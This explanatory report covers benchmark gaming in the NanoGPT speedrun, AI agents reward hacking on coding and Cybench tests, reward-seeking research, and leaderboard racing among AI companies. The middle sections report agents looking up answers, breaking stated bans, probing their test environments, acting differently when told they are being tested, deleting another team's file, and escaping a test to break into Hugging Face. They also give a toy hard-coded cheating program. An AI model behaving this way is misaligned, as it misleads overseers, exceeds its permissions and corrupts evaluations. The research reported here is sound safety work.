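The rule exempts changes that affect only the engineering from the statistical test, because in theory they don't change the loss. In 2025 the holder of the 24th record ran the test anyway and found that records 23 and 24, and probably 22 and 25, averaged a loss of 3.281, which is above the target. Jordan thought he had most likely caused the problem himself by changing some constants while retiming an earlier record. Open code made the mistake easy to find. Jordan let all four records stand in the official history, and the 26th brought the loss back under the target.

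Someone who tests 100 versions with a true loss of exactly 3.28 can also expect about one to pass by luck. A related OpenAI contest has a stricter guide to *record submissions*, which requires entrants to beat the leader by at least 0.005 in loss, more than three times the typical variation between speedrun runs, and to show significance at the same level. The speedrun's rules require no such test for time, although some records beat the previous one by only 0.2 or 0.3 seconds.

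### One text, one machine, one short run

Every record is measured on the same validation text, and the contest has no hidden test data like Kaggle's to reveal overfitting from repeated submissions. The validation text is long and each run trains a model from scratch, so overfitting is probably small, but the rules do not require anyone to test the models on fresh text.

Entrants can also improve how they calculate the loss. One 2026 record saved 0.24 seconds by ruling out impossible next tokens during validation. This makes the probabilities more accurate, but the network doesn't learn any faster.

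Times also depend on the machine. The program that held the record before the Yale entry took 81.8 seconds in its official timing, 80.4 on the students' eight newer H200 chips, and 85.9 on a set of H100s they rented elsewhere. A claimed improvement of half a second is therefore weak evidence of a faster program until someone times both programs on the same machine, as Jordan does for official entries.

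The contest is also biased towards methods that work quickly. The Yale group rejected several optimisers that might do well in a training run lasting months, because they needed more than 1,500 steps to warm up, which is longer than the whole speedrun. The group also found it much easier to add something to the existing program than to replace a part that others had tuned for months. This is a small-scale version of the narrowing that Koch and Peterson describe.

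Speed records can saturate too. *Speedrunning Relational Foundation Model Pretraining* (2026) describes a similar contest for models that learn from databases. Its record of 306 seconds includes 183 seconds of checking and 123 of training. The model had already passed the target by the first scheduled check, so the benchmark could not measure how much sooner it might have passed.

### What helped in larger models

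Few people need a new model as weak as GPT-2. The contest matters mainly if its methods also speed up the training of larger models, and the evidence for that is good for the early methods:

| Method | Evidence from larger models |
|---|---|
| Muon | Developers used it to train Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5, two very large Chinese models. |
| All methods up to mid-October 2024 | A model 12 times as large matched a GPT-2 of its size on a common-sense test for $233 instead of $576. |
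| All methods up to mid-January 2025 | A model nearly three times as large reached its own target in 29.3 minutes instead of 5.8 hours. |
| Less precise arithmetic in the output layer | Entrants in the contest for that larger model removed it in April 2025, along with other changes. |

As a rough comparison, the third row shows that by January 2025 the methods had made training 15 times faster for the small model and 12 times faster for the larger one, so most of the gain carried over to a modestly larger model. Companies' adoption of Muon shows that they thought it useful, but not how much time it saved them. Later work also uses the speedrun for testing. *Turbo-Muon* (2025) tries a faster version of the optimiser on it, then measures faster training steps in a simulated set-up with 1.3 billion parameters.

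Jordan expects some methods to fail at scale, particularly *logit softcapping*, which limits how extreme the model's predictions can be. That example is odd because entrants borrowed the method from Gemma 2, a larger Google model. A record-holder's account of 2025, *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months*, ranks the changes by how generally they should apply, with starting each batch at the beginning of a document first and dropping part of the network's first layer tenth. Jordan's prediction and this ranking are expert guesses. METR also thinks tricks that help only small models probably won't transfer.

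Brunborg's hints are the hardest case. His validation text includes passages from *Moby-Dick* and *The Merchant of Venice* that occur only a few times in the 37 billion tokens. On such passages, a model without hints has a loss of 3.4 to 4.6, while his has a loss of 0.03 to 0.19. Most of the overall gain, though, comes from ordinary phrases. The contest's goal is a good probability model of web text, and a network with a lookup table can be one. But his model reaches a loss of 3.28 partly because the table leaves the network less to learn, so the method may do little to help a company train the network itself faster.

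### "Progress over Points"

In *Progress over Points*, Jin, Hendryx and Nath (2025) argue for more benchmarks like the speedrun. They say that tests made of solved problems limit the kinds of advance researchers can measure and reward. A model that answers another thousand exam questions may be better, but people learn nothing new from its answers. If the task is an open scientific goal, "progress on the benchmark is progress on the science", because a higher score is itself a discovery that other people can reuse. Comparing models then becomes a by-product.

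Jin and colleagues built a version of the speedrun for AI models and had OpenAI's o3 write and improve about 900 programs. The best program cut the time from 175.2 to 172.7 seconds, mainly by storing large matrices in a less precise format. They call this a new record, but the timings are their own, and the official record had already reached 169 seconds in July 2025. The idea may not have been new either, since an entry in the contest for larger models had listed "mixed precision Muon" that April.

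The experiment also shows that a worthwhile goal still needs safeguards. An AI model free to rewrite the whole program could change the data or redefine the loss. Jin and colleagues therefore insert the official data and their own loss calculation when each program runs. They accept that this also blocks honest improvements to the loss calculation.

Their argument is strongest where a computer can measure the goal easily and exactly, as it can with training time, the speed of a piece of code or the size of a file. Few goals of AI research can be measured this way. Researchers also want models that give honest advice, work safely without supervision or help a scientist choose a good experiment. To measure these, they have to use a stand-in, such as a set of questions or the votes of strangers. Even the speedrun uses the time to train a tiny model as a stand-in for the cost of training a large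 one.

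## AI agents that cheat on their tests

Jin and colleagues had to protect their version of the speedrun from the AI model taking part in it. In most of the earlier cases, people decided how to raise a system's score, but an AI *agent*, a model that works through a task in many steps with tools such as web search, can find a shortcut by itself. Researchers call it *reward hacking* when an agent satisfies its grader in a way the task's designers did not intend. The models that copied stored fixes on SWE-Bench Pro were reward hacking.

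### How training can reward a shortcut

Suppose a task asks for a program that counts the vowels in a word, and the model can see three tests: "apple" should give 2, "sky" 0 and "banana" 3. The model could write this:

```
def vowels(word):
    answers = {"apple": 2, "sky": 0, "banana": 3}
    return answers.get(word, 0)
```

The program passes all three tests but can't count vowels. For "orange" it returns 0.

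In *EvilGenie*, Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025) gave agents programming problems that made this kind of cheating easy. They tried to detect it with hidden tests, a language model judge, and a check for edits to the test files. The judge caught clear cases very reliably, and the hidden tests added little.

Developers train models on many such tasks through *reinforcement learning*. The model attempts a task many times, a grader scores each attempt, and training makes the kinds of attempt that scored well more common. Say a model makes 100 attempts at a harder problem. In 95 of them it tries to write a real solution, and 5 of those pass. In the other 5 it writes in the expected answers, and all 5 pass. The shortcut makes up only 5% of the attempts but half of the rewarded ones. The grader gives both kinds of passing attempt the same score, so the model will probably take the shortcut more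 often in the next round.

Models seem to cheat even when they understand the task. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes models that exploited bugs in the scoring code but disavowed such strategies when asked about them. Shortcuts also appear in very simple settings. In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026), Çağatan and Zhao turned a set of classic safety puzzles into text and found that language models pursued the stated reward at the expense of what the designers wanted.

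### An audit of 1,518 runs

The most detailed count of cheating comes from *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, Dawson and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the security company Dreadnode. It tested 22 models from seven developers on 23 puzzles from Cybench, a benchmark of hacking skill. In each puzzle, the agent must break into a practice system and find a hidden piece of text called a *flag*. The puzzles come from past contests, whose entrants often publish their solutions, and the agents could search the web.

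Each model tried each puzzle once under each of three sets of instructions, for a total of 1,518 runs. A language model checked every run for signs of cheating, a program searched for suspicious patterns, and a person settled the remaining disagreements. Looking for a published solution or for the flag in the agent's own testing environment counted as cheating, but reading about general techniques did not.

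With one set of instructions, which didn't mention cheating, the agents passed 210 of 506 runs, and 78 of those passes (37.1 per cent) involved cheating. The average pass rate was 41.5 per cent, but counting only passes with no sign of cheating lowers it to 26.1 per cent. Every model except DeepSeek-R1-0528, which passed none of these runs, cheated at least once.

Most of the searches broke no stated rule, since nobody had told these agents not to look up solutions. They still count as gaming, because a downloaded answer raises the score without requiring any skill at hacking.

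Cheating can inflate published scores. Anthropic had reported that Claude Opus 4.6 passed nearly all of Cybench, and had called the benchmark "saturated". In the Dreadnode runs, the same model passed 20 of the 23 puzzles but cheated on 5 of those 20. Kouremetis and colleagues found no mention of auditing results for cheating in the reports of the four developers that test their models' hacking skills.

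### What instructions changed

A second set of instructions told the agents to solve the puzzle legitimately and not to search for the flag or a solution. The third listed the prohibited actions and warned that taking any of them would mean automatic failure.

| | No instruction | Plain ban | Ban with warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs with a cheating attempt (per cent) | 33.0 | 18.6 | 8.5 |
| Passes | 210 | 204 | 185 |
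| Passes that involved cheating | 78 | 30 | 11 |
| Puzzles solved without cheating (per cent) | 26.1 | 36.0 | 34.4 |

The middle column leaves out Grok 4.20, which mostly stopped without attempting the puzzles.

A few sentences of warning therefore cut cheating attempts by about three quarters but did not end them. Eight models still got at least one pass by cheating after the strongest warning, and in seven cases an agent mentioned the rule and then broke it. Runs with a forbidden web search fell from 161 to 25, while runs in which the agent probed its testing environment rose from 15 to 20. The cases that remained after the warning are better evidence of disobedience than the much larger number in the first column.

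The last row of the table suggests that 26.1 per cent is too low an estimate of what the models could do. Claude Opus 4.8 passed 19 puzzles when nobody mentioned cheating, only 8 of them cleanly. With the plain ban it passed 20, all cleanly, so it had looked up many answers it could have worked out. GPT-5.4 passed 10 when nobody mentioned cheating, only 2 of them cleanly, but solved 9 cleanly under the ban. If the clean results under the two bans are a fair measure of ability, cheating inflated the average score by about 5 to 7 points, not 15. This assumes the auditors did not miss more cheating once the agents had a reason to hide it.

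Other tests suggest that wording matters a lot. Kouremetis and colleagues cite *ImpossibleBench*, a set of coding tasks that a model can pass only by violating the instructions. Stricter wording reduced cheating on these tasks from over 85 per cent to as little as 1 per cent.

### Why the measured rates differ so much

Two earlier audits suggested that cheating on Cybench was rare. According to Kouremetis and colleagues, CAISI, an AI testing centre at NIST, found it in about 0.3 per cent of its logs in 2025. The Meerkat study (2026) found it in 16 of 464 successful runs, or 3.4 per cent.

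The AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government research body, audited runs of its own hacking tests. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that every model it checked tried to cheat at least some of the time. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) gives cheating rates for five models, with 475 runs each.

| Audit | What the rate counts | Rate (per cent) |
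|---|---|---|
| CAISI | Cybench logs with cheating | 0.3 |
| Meerkat | Successful Cybench runs that involved cheating | 3.4 |
| AISI | Runs with a detected attempt, by model | 7.8 to 14.1 |
| Kouremetis and colleagues | Runs with an attempt, no instruction | 33.0 |
| Kouremetis and colleagues | Passes that involved cheating, no instruction | 37.1 |

The choice of unit explains some of the spread. In 78 of Kouremetis and colleagues' 506 runs without an instruction, the agent both cheated and passed. This gives a third rate, 15.4 per cent, which is less than half the rate for passes alone because it divides the same 78 runs by all runs instead of only those that passed.

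Definitions of cheating also differ. Kouremetis and colleagues counted as cheating a search that named the contest, even if the agent found nothing useful, while Meerkat looked only at successful runs. AISI counts any action outside a task's scope or against its rules. Other evaluators may also routinely tell agents not to cheat, which would lower the cheating rates they report.

Internet access probably had the largest effect on the cheating rate in the Dreadnode runs. Of the 167 attempts to cheat without an instruction, all but 6 involved a web search. Without internet access, the rate might have been close to 1 per cent, unless the agents had tried another way to cheat.

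The cheating rate can vary with the tasks, even when the same organisation measures it. Kouremetis and colleagues cite METR's finding that models cheated in 0.7 per cent of runs on its general tasks but in over 30 per cent on research engineering tasks. They also cite a chess test by Palisade Research in which o3, facing a stronger opponent, tried to hack the game in 88 per cent of runs. Comparing two models' cheating rates makes little sense unless both rates come from the same audit.

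All these figures may be too low, because auditors can count only the cheating they detect. AISI treats its rates as lower bounds. When AISI asked the models about their attempts to cheat, the models described the attempts as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning often didn't mention the cheating.

Careful checking also takes time, which is scarce when companies release models quickly. AISI reads through runs by hand before it publishes a capability result, and warns that pressure to keep up could make such checks difficult. It notes that cheating significantly affected METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol.

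Some agents have acted well outside the limits of their tests. One of AISI's tasks was impossible to solve because of a configuration mistake, and the agent tried to reach the institute's testing systems from an outside service. The attempt set off a security alert but did no damage. In a more serious case in July 2026, OpenAI agents escaped a controlled test and broke into the AI platform Hugging Face while looking for the answers to a security evaluation. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a Ukrainian news report on newer and more encouraging results, mentions the incident.

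### Whether newer models cheat less

Those results come from Gray Swan, an AI safety company that launched a public tracker on 1 December 2026. *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) reported, under the line "The end of reward hacking?", that OpenAI's and Anthropic's newest models were far less likely to cheat.

Gray Swan's test has 25 scenarios in 11 environments and repeats each variant five times, according to Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*. OpenAI and Anthropic made the seven models with the lowest rates:

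| Model | Reward-hacking rate (per cent) |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1 |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8 |

The gap between 4 and 50 per cent is far too large to be due to chance. The gap between 0.8 and 4.1 per cent is less informative, because a model that always cheated in one scenario and never in the other 24 would have a rate of 4 per cent. The test also covers some behaviour that other audits would not call cheating. In one run, an agent meant to free up space in a shared store deleted a large file that another team was using.

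Gray Swan's comparison is between companies. It doesn't tell us whether GPT-6.2 Astra cheats less than OpenAI's earlier models did. The Dreadnode audit allows some comparisons of that kind, though with older models. These are the numbers of puzzles, out of 23, on which each model attempted to cheat:

| Model | No instruction | Plain ban | Ban with warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 7 | 7 | 1 |
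| Claude Opus 4.7 | 10 | 5 | 1 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 15 | 2 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 13 | 4 | 0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 13 | 7 | 2 |
| GPT-5.5 | 5 | 2 | 1 |

Kouremetis and colleagues advise readers to ignore differences of four puzzles or fewer. Even so, the newer Claude models clearly took more shortcuts when shortcuts weren't banned, while GPT-5.5 took fewer than GPT-5.4. Opus 4.8 seems better at obeying a ban but no less inclined to look for shortcuts. In AISI's tests, the cheating rate of OpenAI's models hardly changed from one version to the next: 14.1 per cent for GPT-5.4, 11.4 for GPT-5.5 and 12.6 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Across developers, AISI found no clear link between a model's capability and how often it cheated, and thinks the details of each model's training matter more.

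Some early evidence suggests a real drop in cheating from Claude Fable 5.1 to 5.2. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, the pseudonymous researcher peralice (2026) gave both models a task with a tempting shortcut. Fable 5.1 took it in 57 per cent of runs and Fable 5.2 in 34 per cent. Across a set of such tasks, Fable 5.2 cheated about 10 per cent of the time and Opus 5.5 about 30 per cent.

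The researcher then told the models, in one line at the start of the first task, that it was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Fable 5.1's rate barely changed, from 57 to 53 per cent, but Fable 5.2's fell from 34 to 7. So a low rate on a test that a model recognises may be a poor guide to how it behaves in ordinary work. The extra line might also have reminded the models to behave well, like the Dreadnode instructions. The experiments took only a couple of days, and peralice calls the results very tentative. Fable 5.2 still cheated on a separate coding task with a flawed grader.

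### Learning to please the grader

A model that cheats less when it thinks someone is measuring its behaviour may have learned to act on its beliefs about what its grader rewards. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) calls this *reward-seeking*. It is hard to observe because a reward-seeking model behaves identically to one that is trying to help its users whenever the grader rewards what users want.

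The researchers, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, therefore made the two conflict:

1. They generated thousands of documents, such as news articles and style guides, about a world in which the grader prefers one harmless coding style, A, and users prefer another, B.
2. They trained one copy of a model on these documents, and a second copy on documents with the two preferences swapped.
3. They gave both copies the same programming tasks and counted how often each one used style A.

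They then calculated the gap between the copies:

gap = log(R₁ / (1 − R₁)) − log(R₂ / (1 − R₂))

R₁ is the share of programs in style A when the grader prefers A, and R₂ is the share when users prefer it. A positive gap means the model follows the grader's preference rather than the users'. The logarithms keep a real change visible even when the model almost always or almost never uses a style.

To check the method, Højmark and colleagues trained three versions of an open model, each to please a different audience: the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, the method correctly identified whom each version had learned to please.

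They then applied it to versions of o3 saved at different stages of a training run that included no safety training. Across 14 sets of coding tasks, later versions tended to side more with the grader when its preferences conflicted with those of the users, OpenAI's leadership or a fictional European law. When two of those other parties conflicted, how much the model favoured one over the other changed comparatively little.

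A further test used honesty instead of coding style. The model had promised a supervisor to be honest, but could complete its task only by breaking the promise. The table gives the share of runs in which it did so:

| Version of o3 | Believes the grader rewards finishing the task (per cent) | Believes the grader rewards honesty (per cent) |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40 | 24 |
| Late in training | 87 | 9 |

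By the formula above, the gap grew from about 0.7 to 4.2. The late version's behaviour changed because it learned that the grader preferred honesty. The documents had not taught it to break promises, since it had done so at nearly the same 87 per cent rate before it read them.

These experiments are strong evidence that the model's beliefs about the grader affected what it did, and that the effect grew during this training run. However, the versions tested are not the o3 that OpenAI released, and the trend was stronger on some tasks than on others. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026), a course project, looked for the same effect in Olmo 3, an open model whose developers published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find it. Reinforcement learning therefore doesn't always produce measurable reward-seeking, and nobody yet knows which differences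 between the two training runs matter.

Learning to cheat may also make a model seek reward more in general. Højmark and colleagues compared an open model from OpenAI with a copy trained in reward hacking. Switching the grader's preferences changed the original's behaviour by an average of 33 percentage points and the copy's by 86. InternetUA mentions Anthropic research from August 2026 in which models that had learned to cheat during training went on to misbehave in more serious ways.

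Training on a wide variety of tasks may be one cause of this cheating. Suppose a developer has enough computing power for 10,000 practice attempts, split evenly among the kinds of task. A trick that works on only one kind can be practised in 1,000 attempts if there are 10 kinds, but in only 10 attempts if there are 1,000. Working out what the grader checks can earn a reward on every kind of task, so the agent may practise that habit in all 10,000 attempts either way. Greater variety therefore gives the general habit a larger advantage over narrow tricks.

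In the simplified mathematical model in the essay *Physics of RL*, reward-seeking dominates by the end of training if the training is varied enough, even when it starts out very rare. Teun van der Weij and colleagues, from Apollo Research, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, developed a more general framework for measuring why a trait becomes more common. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) describes how they checked it against several kinds of reinforcement learning. The framework predicts that, for a fixed amount of computing power, more varied training favours strategies that work across many tasks, such as reward-seeking.

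Solving problems honestly and looking for shortcuts can both work across many tasks, so training on varied tasks does not by itself determine which one a model learns. But the obvious way for a company to get high scores on many benchmarks is to train on many kinds of automatically graded tasks, and where the graders accept shortcuts, this training may also teach the model to look for them.

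## The contest for first place among AI companies in 2026

AI companies compete on dozens of benchmarks, but buyers and journalists often want a single ranking. The testing company Artificial Analysis publishes one called the Intelligence Index. Between September and November 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each led it or tied for the lead.

### How nine tests become one number

Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* describes the index as a weighted average of nine tests in four categories, each worth a quarter of the total:

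| Category | Test | Content | Weight (per cent) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge work | AA-Briefcase | Long office projects with thousands of files | 15 |
| | AutomationBench-AA | Chores across several business apps | 5 |
| | GDP.pdf | Questions about long professional documents | 5 |
| Coding | FrontierCode 2.0 | Changes to open-source projects | 15 |
| | Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Work on a computer's command line | 10 |
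| Science | Terminal-Bench-Science | Research tasks on the command line | 15 |
| | CritPt v2 | Hard physics problems | 10 |
| General | AA-Omniscience | Factual knowledge (10) and admitting ignorance (5) | 15 |
| | HLE-Diamond | Difficult academic questions | 10 |

If sᵢ is a model's score out of 100 on test i and wᵢ is the weight of that test, then:

index = Σ wᵢ × sᵢ

A ten-point gain on FrontierCode raises the index by 1.5 points, compared with 0.5 for the same gain on GDP.pdf. The AI researcher Sebastian Raschka lists Mistral Large 4's category scores as 40.6 for knowledge work, 18.9 for coding, 13.0 for science and 31.7 for general questions. Their average is 26.05, close to the model's official total of 26.0.

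AI judges grade AA-Briefcase partly by comparing pairs of submissions, so the results have to be converted before they count towards the index. Artificial Analysis turns them into an Elo rating like Arena's, subtracts 500 and divides by 2,000. A rating of 1,700 becomes a score of 60 out of 100 and contributes 9 points to the index. Artificial Analysis uses three judges to limit any bias towards one model family. They are models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, companies whose other models are being ranked.

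Several heavily weighted tests are short. CritPt has 40 problems, Terminal-Bench has 66 and Terminal-Bench-Science has 70. If every task is an independent sample, the choice of tasks typically moves a model's total score by about 1.5 points. When two models attempt the same tasks, some of this variation affects both in the same way, but a one-point lead is still weak evidence that one model is better.

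### Who led in autumn 2026

The year began with a near tie. GPT-5.2 scored 50, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 49 and Gemini 3 Pro scored 48, according to The Decoder's *New Artificial Analysis benchmark shows OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google locked*. In February Google took a four-point lead, which The Decoder's *Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview tops Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index* reported. These were the main events of the autumn:

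| Date | Index version | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 September | 4.1.1 | Claude Fable 5.1 is first with 66 |
| 3 September | 4.1.1 | GPT-6 Astra enters with 61 |
| 9 September | 4.3 | Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra tie for first with 53 |
| 30 September | 4.3 | Gemini 4 Argon enters with 53, level with GPT-6 Astra |
| 27 October | 5 | Claude Opus 5.5 is first with 58 and GPT-6 Astra second with 57 |
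| 28 October | 5 | Gemini 4 Carbon is first with 59 |
| 9–10 November | 5 | Claude Fable 5.2 takes first place, with a score of 65 |
| 17 November | 5 | GPT-6.2 Astra is second, with about 62 |
| 18 November | 5 | Gemini 4 Neon is third with 61 |

The September rows show how much the choice of tests matters. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Claude Fable 5.1 leads the AI index* (2026) gives Fable 5.1's first score, and Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra (max)* gives Astra's, which was 5 points lower. On 4 September, Artificial Analysis (2026) doubled the weight of private test data to 40 per cent "to prevent gaming". It changed two more tests on 7 September, according to its *AI Model & API Providers Analysis*.

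The two models then had equal scores. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra ties leadership with Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) reports that Astra scored 59 per cent on the new Terminal-Bench and Fable 5.1 scored 52. Under version 5 in October, Astra led Fable 5.1 by at least 2 points, so the two had swapped places within two months.

Google held first place for less than two weeks in late October with Gemini 4 Carbon. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) reports that it scored best on four of the nine tests, but none of the coding tests. Anthropic then retook the lead with Fable 5.2. The Chinese technology site ifanr's *刚刚，Claude Fable 5.2 登顶世界第一，一夜斩杀 Opus 5.5* (2026) announced that the title of world's strongest model had changed hands again. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)* gives the model a score of 65.

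A week later, an OpenAI model came within about 3 points of Fable 5.2 on the Intelligence Index, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). Google released Gemini 4 Neon the next day. It was Google's fourth model in seven weeks, after Argon, Carbon and Hydrogen, according to Artificial Analysis' *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026).

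### A contest with one prize

A simple model explains why companies might fight over a few points. Suppose Ash and Birch, the two teams from the receipt example, now run companies, and a $100 million contract goes to whichever tops the leaderboard. Luck typically moves the gap between their scores by 2 points. The value of one extra point to Ash then depends on how close the contest is:

| Ash's position | Chance of winning now (per cent) | Chance with one more point (per cent) | Value of the point |
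|---|---|---|---|
| 6 points behind | 0.1 | 0.6 | $0.5 million |
| Level | 50 | 69 | $19 million |
| 6 points ahead | 99.9 | 99.98 | $0.1 million |

Now suppose that each company can gain a point by moving ten engineers away from checking faded receipts. The leaderboard has no faded receipts, but neglecting them will cost the company $10 million in lost customers. These are the expected profits in millions of dollars, with Ash's first:

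| | Birch keeps its checks | Birch drops its checks |
|---|---|---|
| Ash keeps its checks | 50, 50 | 31, 59 |
| Ash drops its checks | 59, 31 | 40, 40 |

Ash earns $9 million more by dropping its checks whatever Birch does, and the same is true for Birch. Both therefore drop them, their extra points cancel out, and each is $10 million worse off than if both had kept them.

The result depends on the size of the prize and the value of the neglected work. If customers tested faded receipts before signing, dropping the checks might cost $30 million, so both companies would keep the checks. A company that gained its benchmark point with a better reading method would also benefit its customers.

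### Racing at the expense of safety

Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman analysed a more dangerous contest in *Racing to the Precipice* (2016). Several teams try to build the first very powerful AI, and each chooses how careful to be. Team i has a capability cᵢ and a safety level sᵢ between 0 and 1. The team with the highest cᵢ − sᵢ wins, so care slows a team down. The winner's AI is safe with probability sᵢ and otherwise causes a disaster for everyone.

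A team values its own safe victory at 1, a rival's safe victory at 1 − e, and a disaster at 0, where e measures enmity. At e = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's victory as bad as a disaster.

Suppose all the teams know one another's capabilities and the leader is ahead of the runner-up by Δ. If the leader chooses safety s and wins, the runner-up can expect s(1 − e). To win instead, the runner-up must cut its own safety to just below s − Δ, which is then also what it can expect. It will do this if s − Δ is greater than s(1 − e), or in other words if s is greater than Δ/e. To stay ahead, the leader therefore chooses

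s = Δ / e, up to a maximum of 1

With enmity of 0.5, a lead of 0.3 gives a safety level of 0.6 and a 40 per cent chance of disaster. If the lead shrinks to 0.1, the safety level falls to 0.2 and the chance of disaster rises to 80 per cent.

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman found that more teams and more enmity between them can increase the danger, especially when taking risks matters more than skill. They also found that the danger grows when teams know more about each other's capabilities. A public leaderboard gives companies this information, though only about models that someone has tested.

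The model's assumptions fit the 2026 contest only loosely. The model has one race with one final winner, whereas the company in first place on the index changed every few weeks. It treats all safety work as a delay, but some of that work makes an AI system more useful to customers. It also doesn't include agreements between teams or regulation.

### How often companies released models

If companies are racing, they should release models quickly when scores are close. This table gives the days between Artificial Analysis' reports on successive models, and the rise in score on a single version of the index:

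| New model | Earlier model | Interval (days) | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | GPT-6 Sol | 7 | 4 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Gemini 4 Carbon | 21 | 1 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | Gemini 4 Argon | 28 | 9 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | GPT-6.1 Sol | 49 | 2 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Claude Fable 5.1 | 70 | about 10 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | GPT-6 Astra | 75 | 5 |

The seven-day interval comes from Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6.1 Sol replaces GPT-6 Sol* (2026). Google had been releasing models quickly before the autumn too. Fortune's *Google shipped four Gemini Flash models in 106 days* (2026) describes its run of smaller, cheaper models, and 9to5Google reported that Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, had spoken of "releasing models almost at a monthly cadence". Four models in 106 days is an average of about 35 days between releases, compared with about 16 in the seven weeks to 18 November.

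Short intervals between releases are consistent with racing, but they don't prove it. A company may release more often because it can train and test models faster, or prefers several small updates to one large one. GPT-6 Astra came out two days after Fable 5.1, and Neon one day after GPT-6.2 Astra. That timing may be deliberate, but when several companies release a model every few weeks, some launches will fall close together by chance.

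### Safety testing and other neglected work

The best evidence that competition has made AI companies less careful comes from reports about OpenAI before 2026. The *Washington Post* reported in July 2024 that the company had limited safety testing of GPT-4o to one week to meet a launch date. In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI was giving some testers days instead of months, and its sources blamed competitive pressure. OpenAI replied that it had made its tests more efficient, partly by automating them. The sources described pressure from rivals' products in general and did not say that OpenAI had cut tests to win a leaderboard.

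The index allows a small check on the contest model, because it gives not guessing only half the weight of factual accuracy. Artificial Analysis's hallucination rate measures how often a model guesses when it lacks the answer. From Argon to Carbon, this rate rose from 4 to 11 per cent, which lowered Google's score by 7 × 0.05 = 0.35 index points. Accuracy rose by 10 percentage points, which added 10 × 0.10 = 1 point. A company can therefore raise its score with a model that answers more questions correctly but also guesses more often when it lacks the answer.

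The hallucination rate of OpenAI's models fell from 92 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51 per cent for GPT-6 Astra, then rose to 59 per cent for GPT-6.2 Astra as the total score increased. These figures don't suggest that companies are steadily abandoning a quality that has a low weight in the total score, and they can't show how much effort a company put into it.

### Leaderboards, customers and computing power

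Companies had strong reasons to release models quickly even without a leaderboard. In July, Axios' *Google releases series of new cheaper Gemini models* (2026) argued that the competition had moved "from benchmark bragging rights" to offering the best model at the lowest price. Much of the autumn's competition fits this description. GPT-6.1 Sol came within a point of GPT-6 Astra at less than a quarter of the cost per task. Neon improved on Carbon by only one point, but it cost about 17 per cent less per task at standard prices and took about 40 per cent less time.

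OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* also emphasises cost and usage limits. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Sol even though it scored 3 points lower than its predecessor on Artificial Analysis' separate index of coding agents. If OpenAI cared only about its rank, it would have had little reason to release the model.

Carbon is better evidence that first place itself attracts companies. It topped the index while Google offered it only to selected users, so the publicity came before most customers could buy it. But Google may have limited access for other reasons, such as a shortage of computing power or a wish to release it cautiously.

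Computing power also affects the rankings directly. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 35 at its lowest effort setting and 58 at its highest, where each task cost ten times as much, according to Artificial Analysis. Fable 5.2 scored 65, at $26.54 and 44 minutes per task. Some customers will pay that for a hard problem, but many will use a lower setting and get weaker results than those behind the headline score. Larger models also need more computing power to train, and Pichai said Google would need "much larger base models" for the next generation.

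The effect of rankings on investors is the hardest to isolate. Investors see the same rankings as everyone else, but they also see sales, costs and access to chips. A higher score usually comes with a better product, so a rise in funding after a launch would not show whether the score or the product had impressed them.

### Four launch tables in September

In the first days of September, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all released models and published tables comparing them with their rivals. Marie (2026), in *The Era of Agentic Benchmaxxing*, shows why these tables are hard to compare. One test the announcements shared was DeepSWE, the coding test that Artificial Analysis had adopted after SWE-Bench Pro:

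| Model | Developer | Launch score on DeepSWE (per cent) | Coding Agent Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Muse Spark 1.3 | Meta | 75.4 | 54 |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 74.1 | 62 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 73.7 | – |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Anthropic | 67.4 | 62 |

The scores in the last column come from Artificial Analysis, which combined DeepSWE with two other coding tests. Meta's model had the highest launch score, but it was 8 points behind the two leaders on this wider measure. The top three launch scores are also too close to rank, because DeepSWE has 113 tasks and chance typically moves a score near 75 per cent by about 4 points. In Artificial Analysis's own run of DeepSWE, GPT-6 Astra scored 68 per cent.

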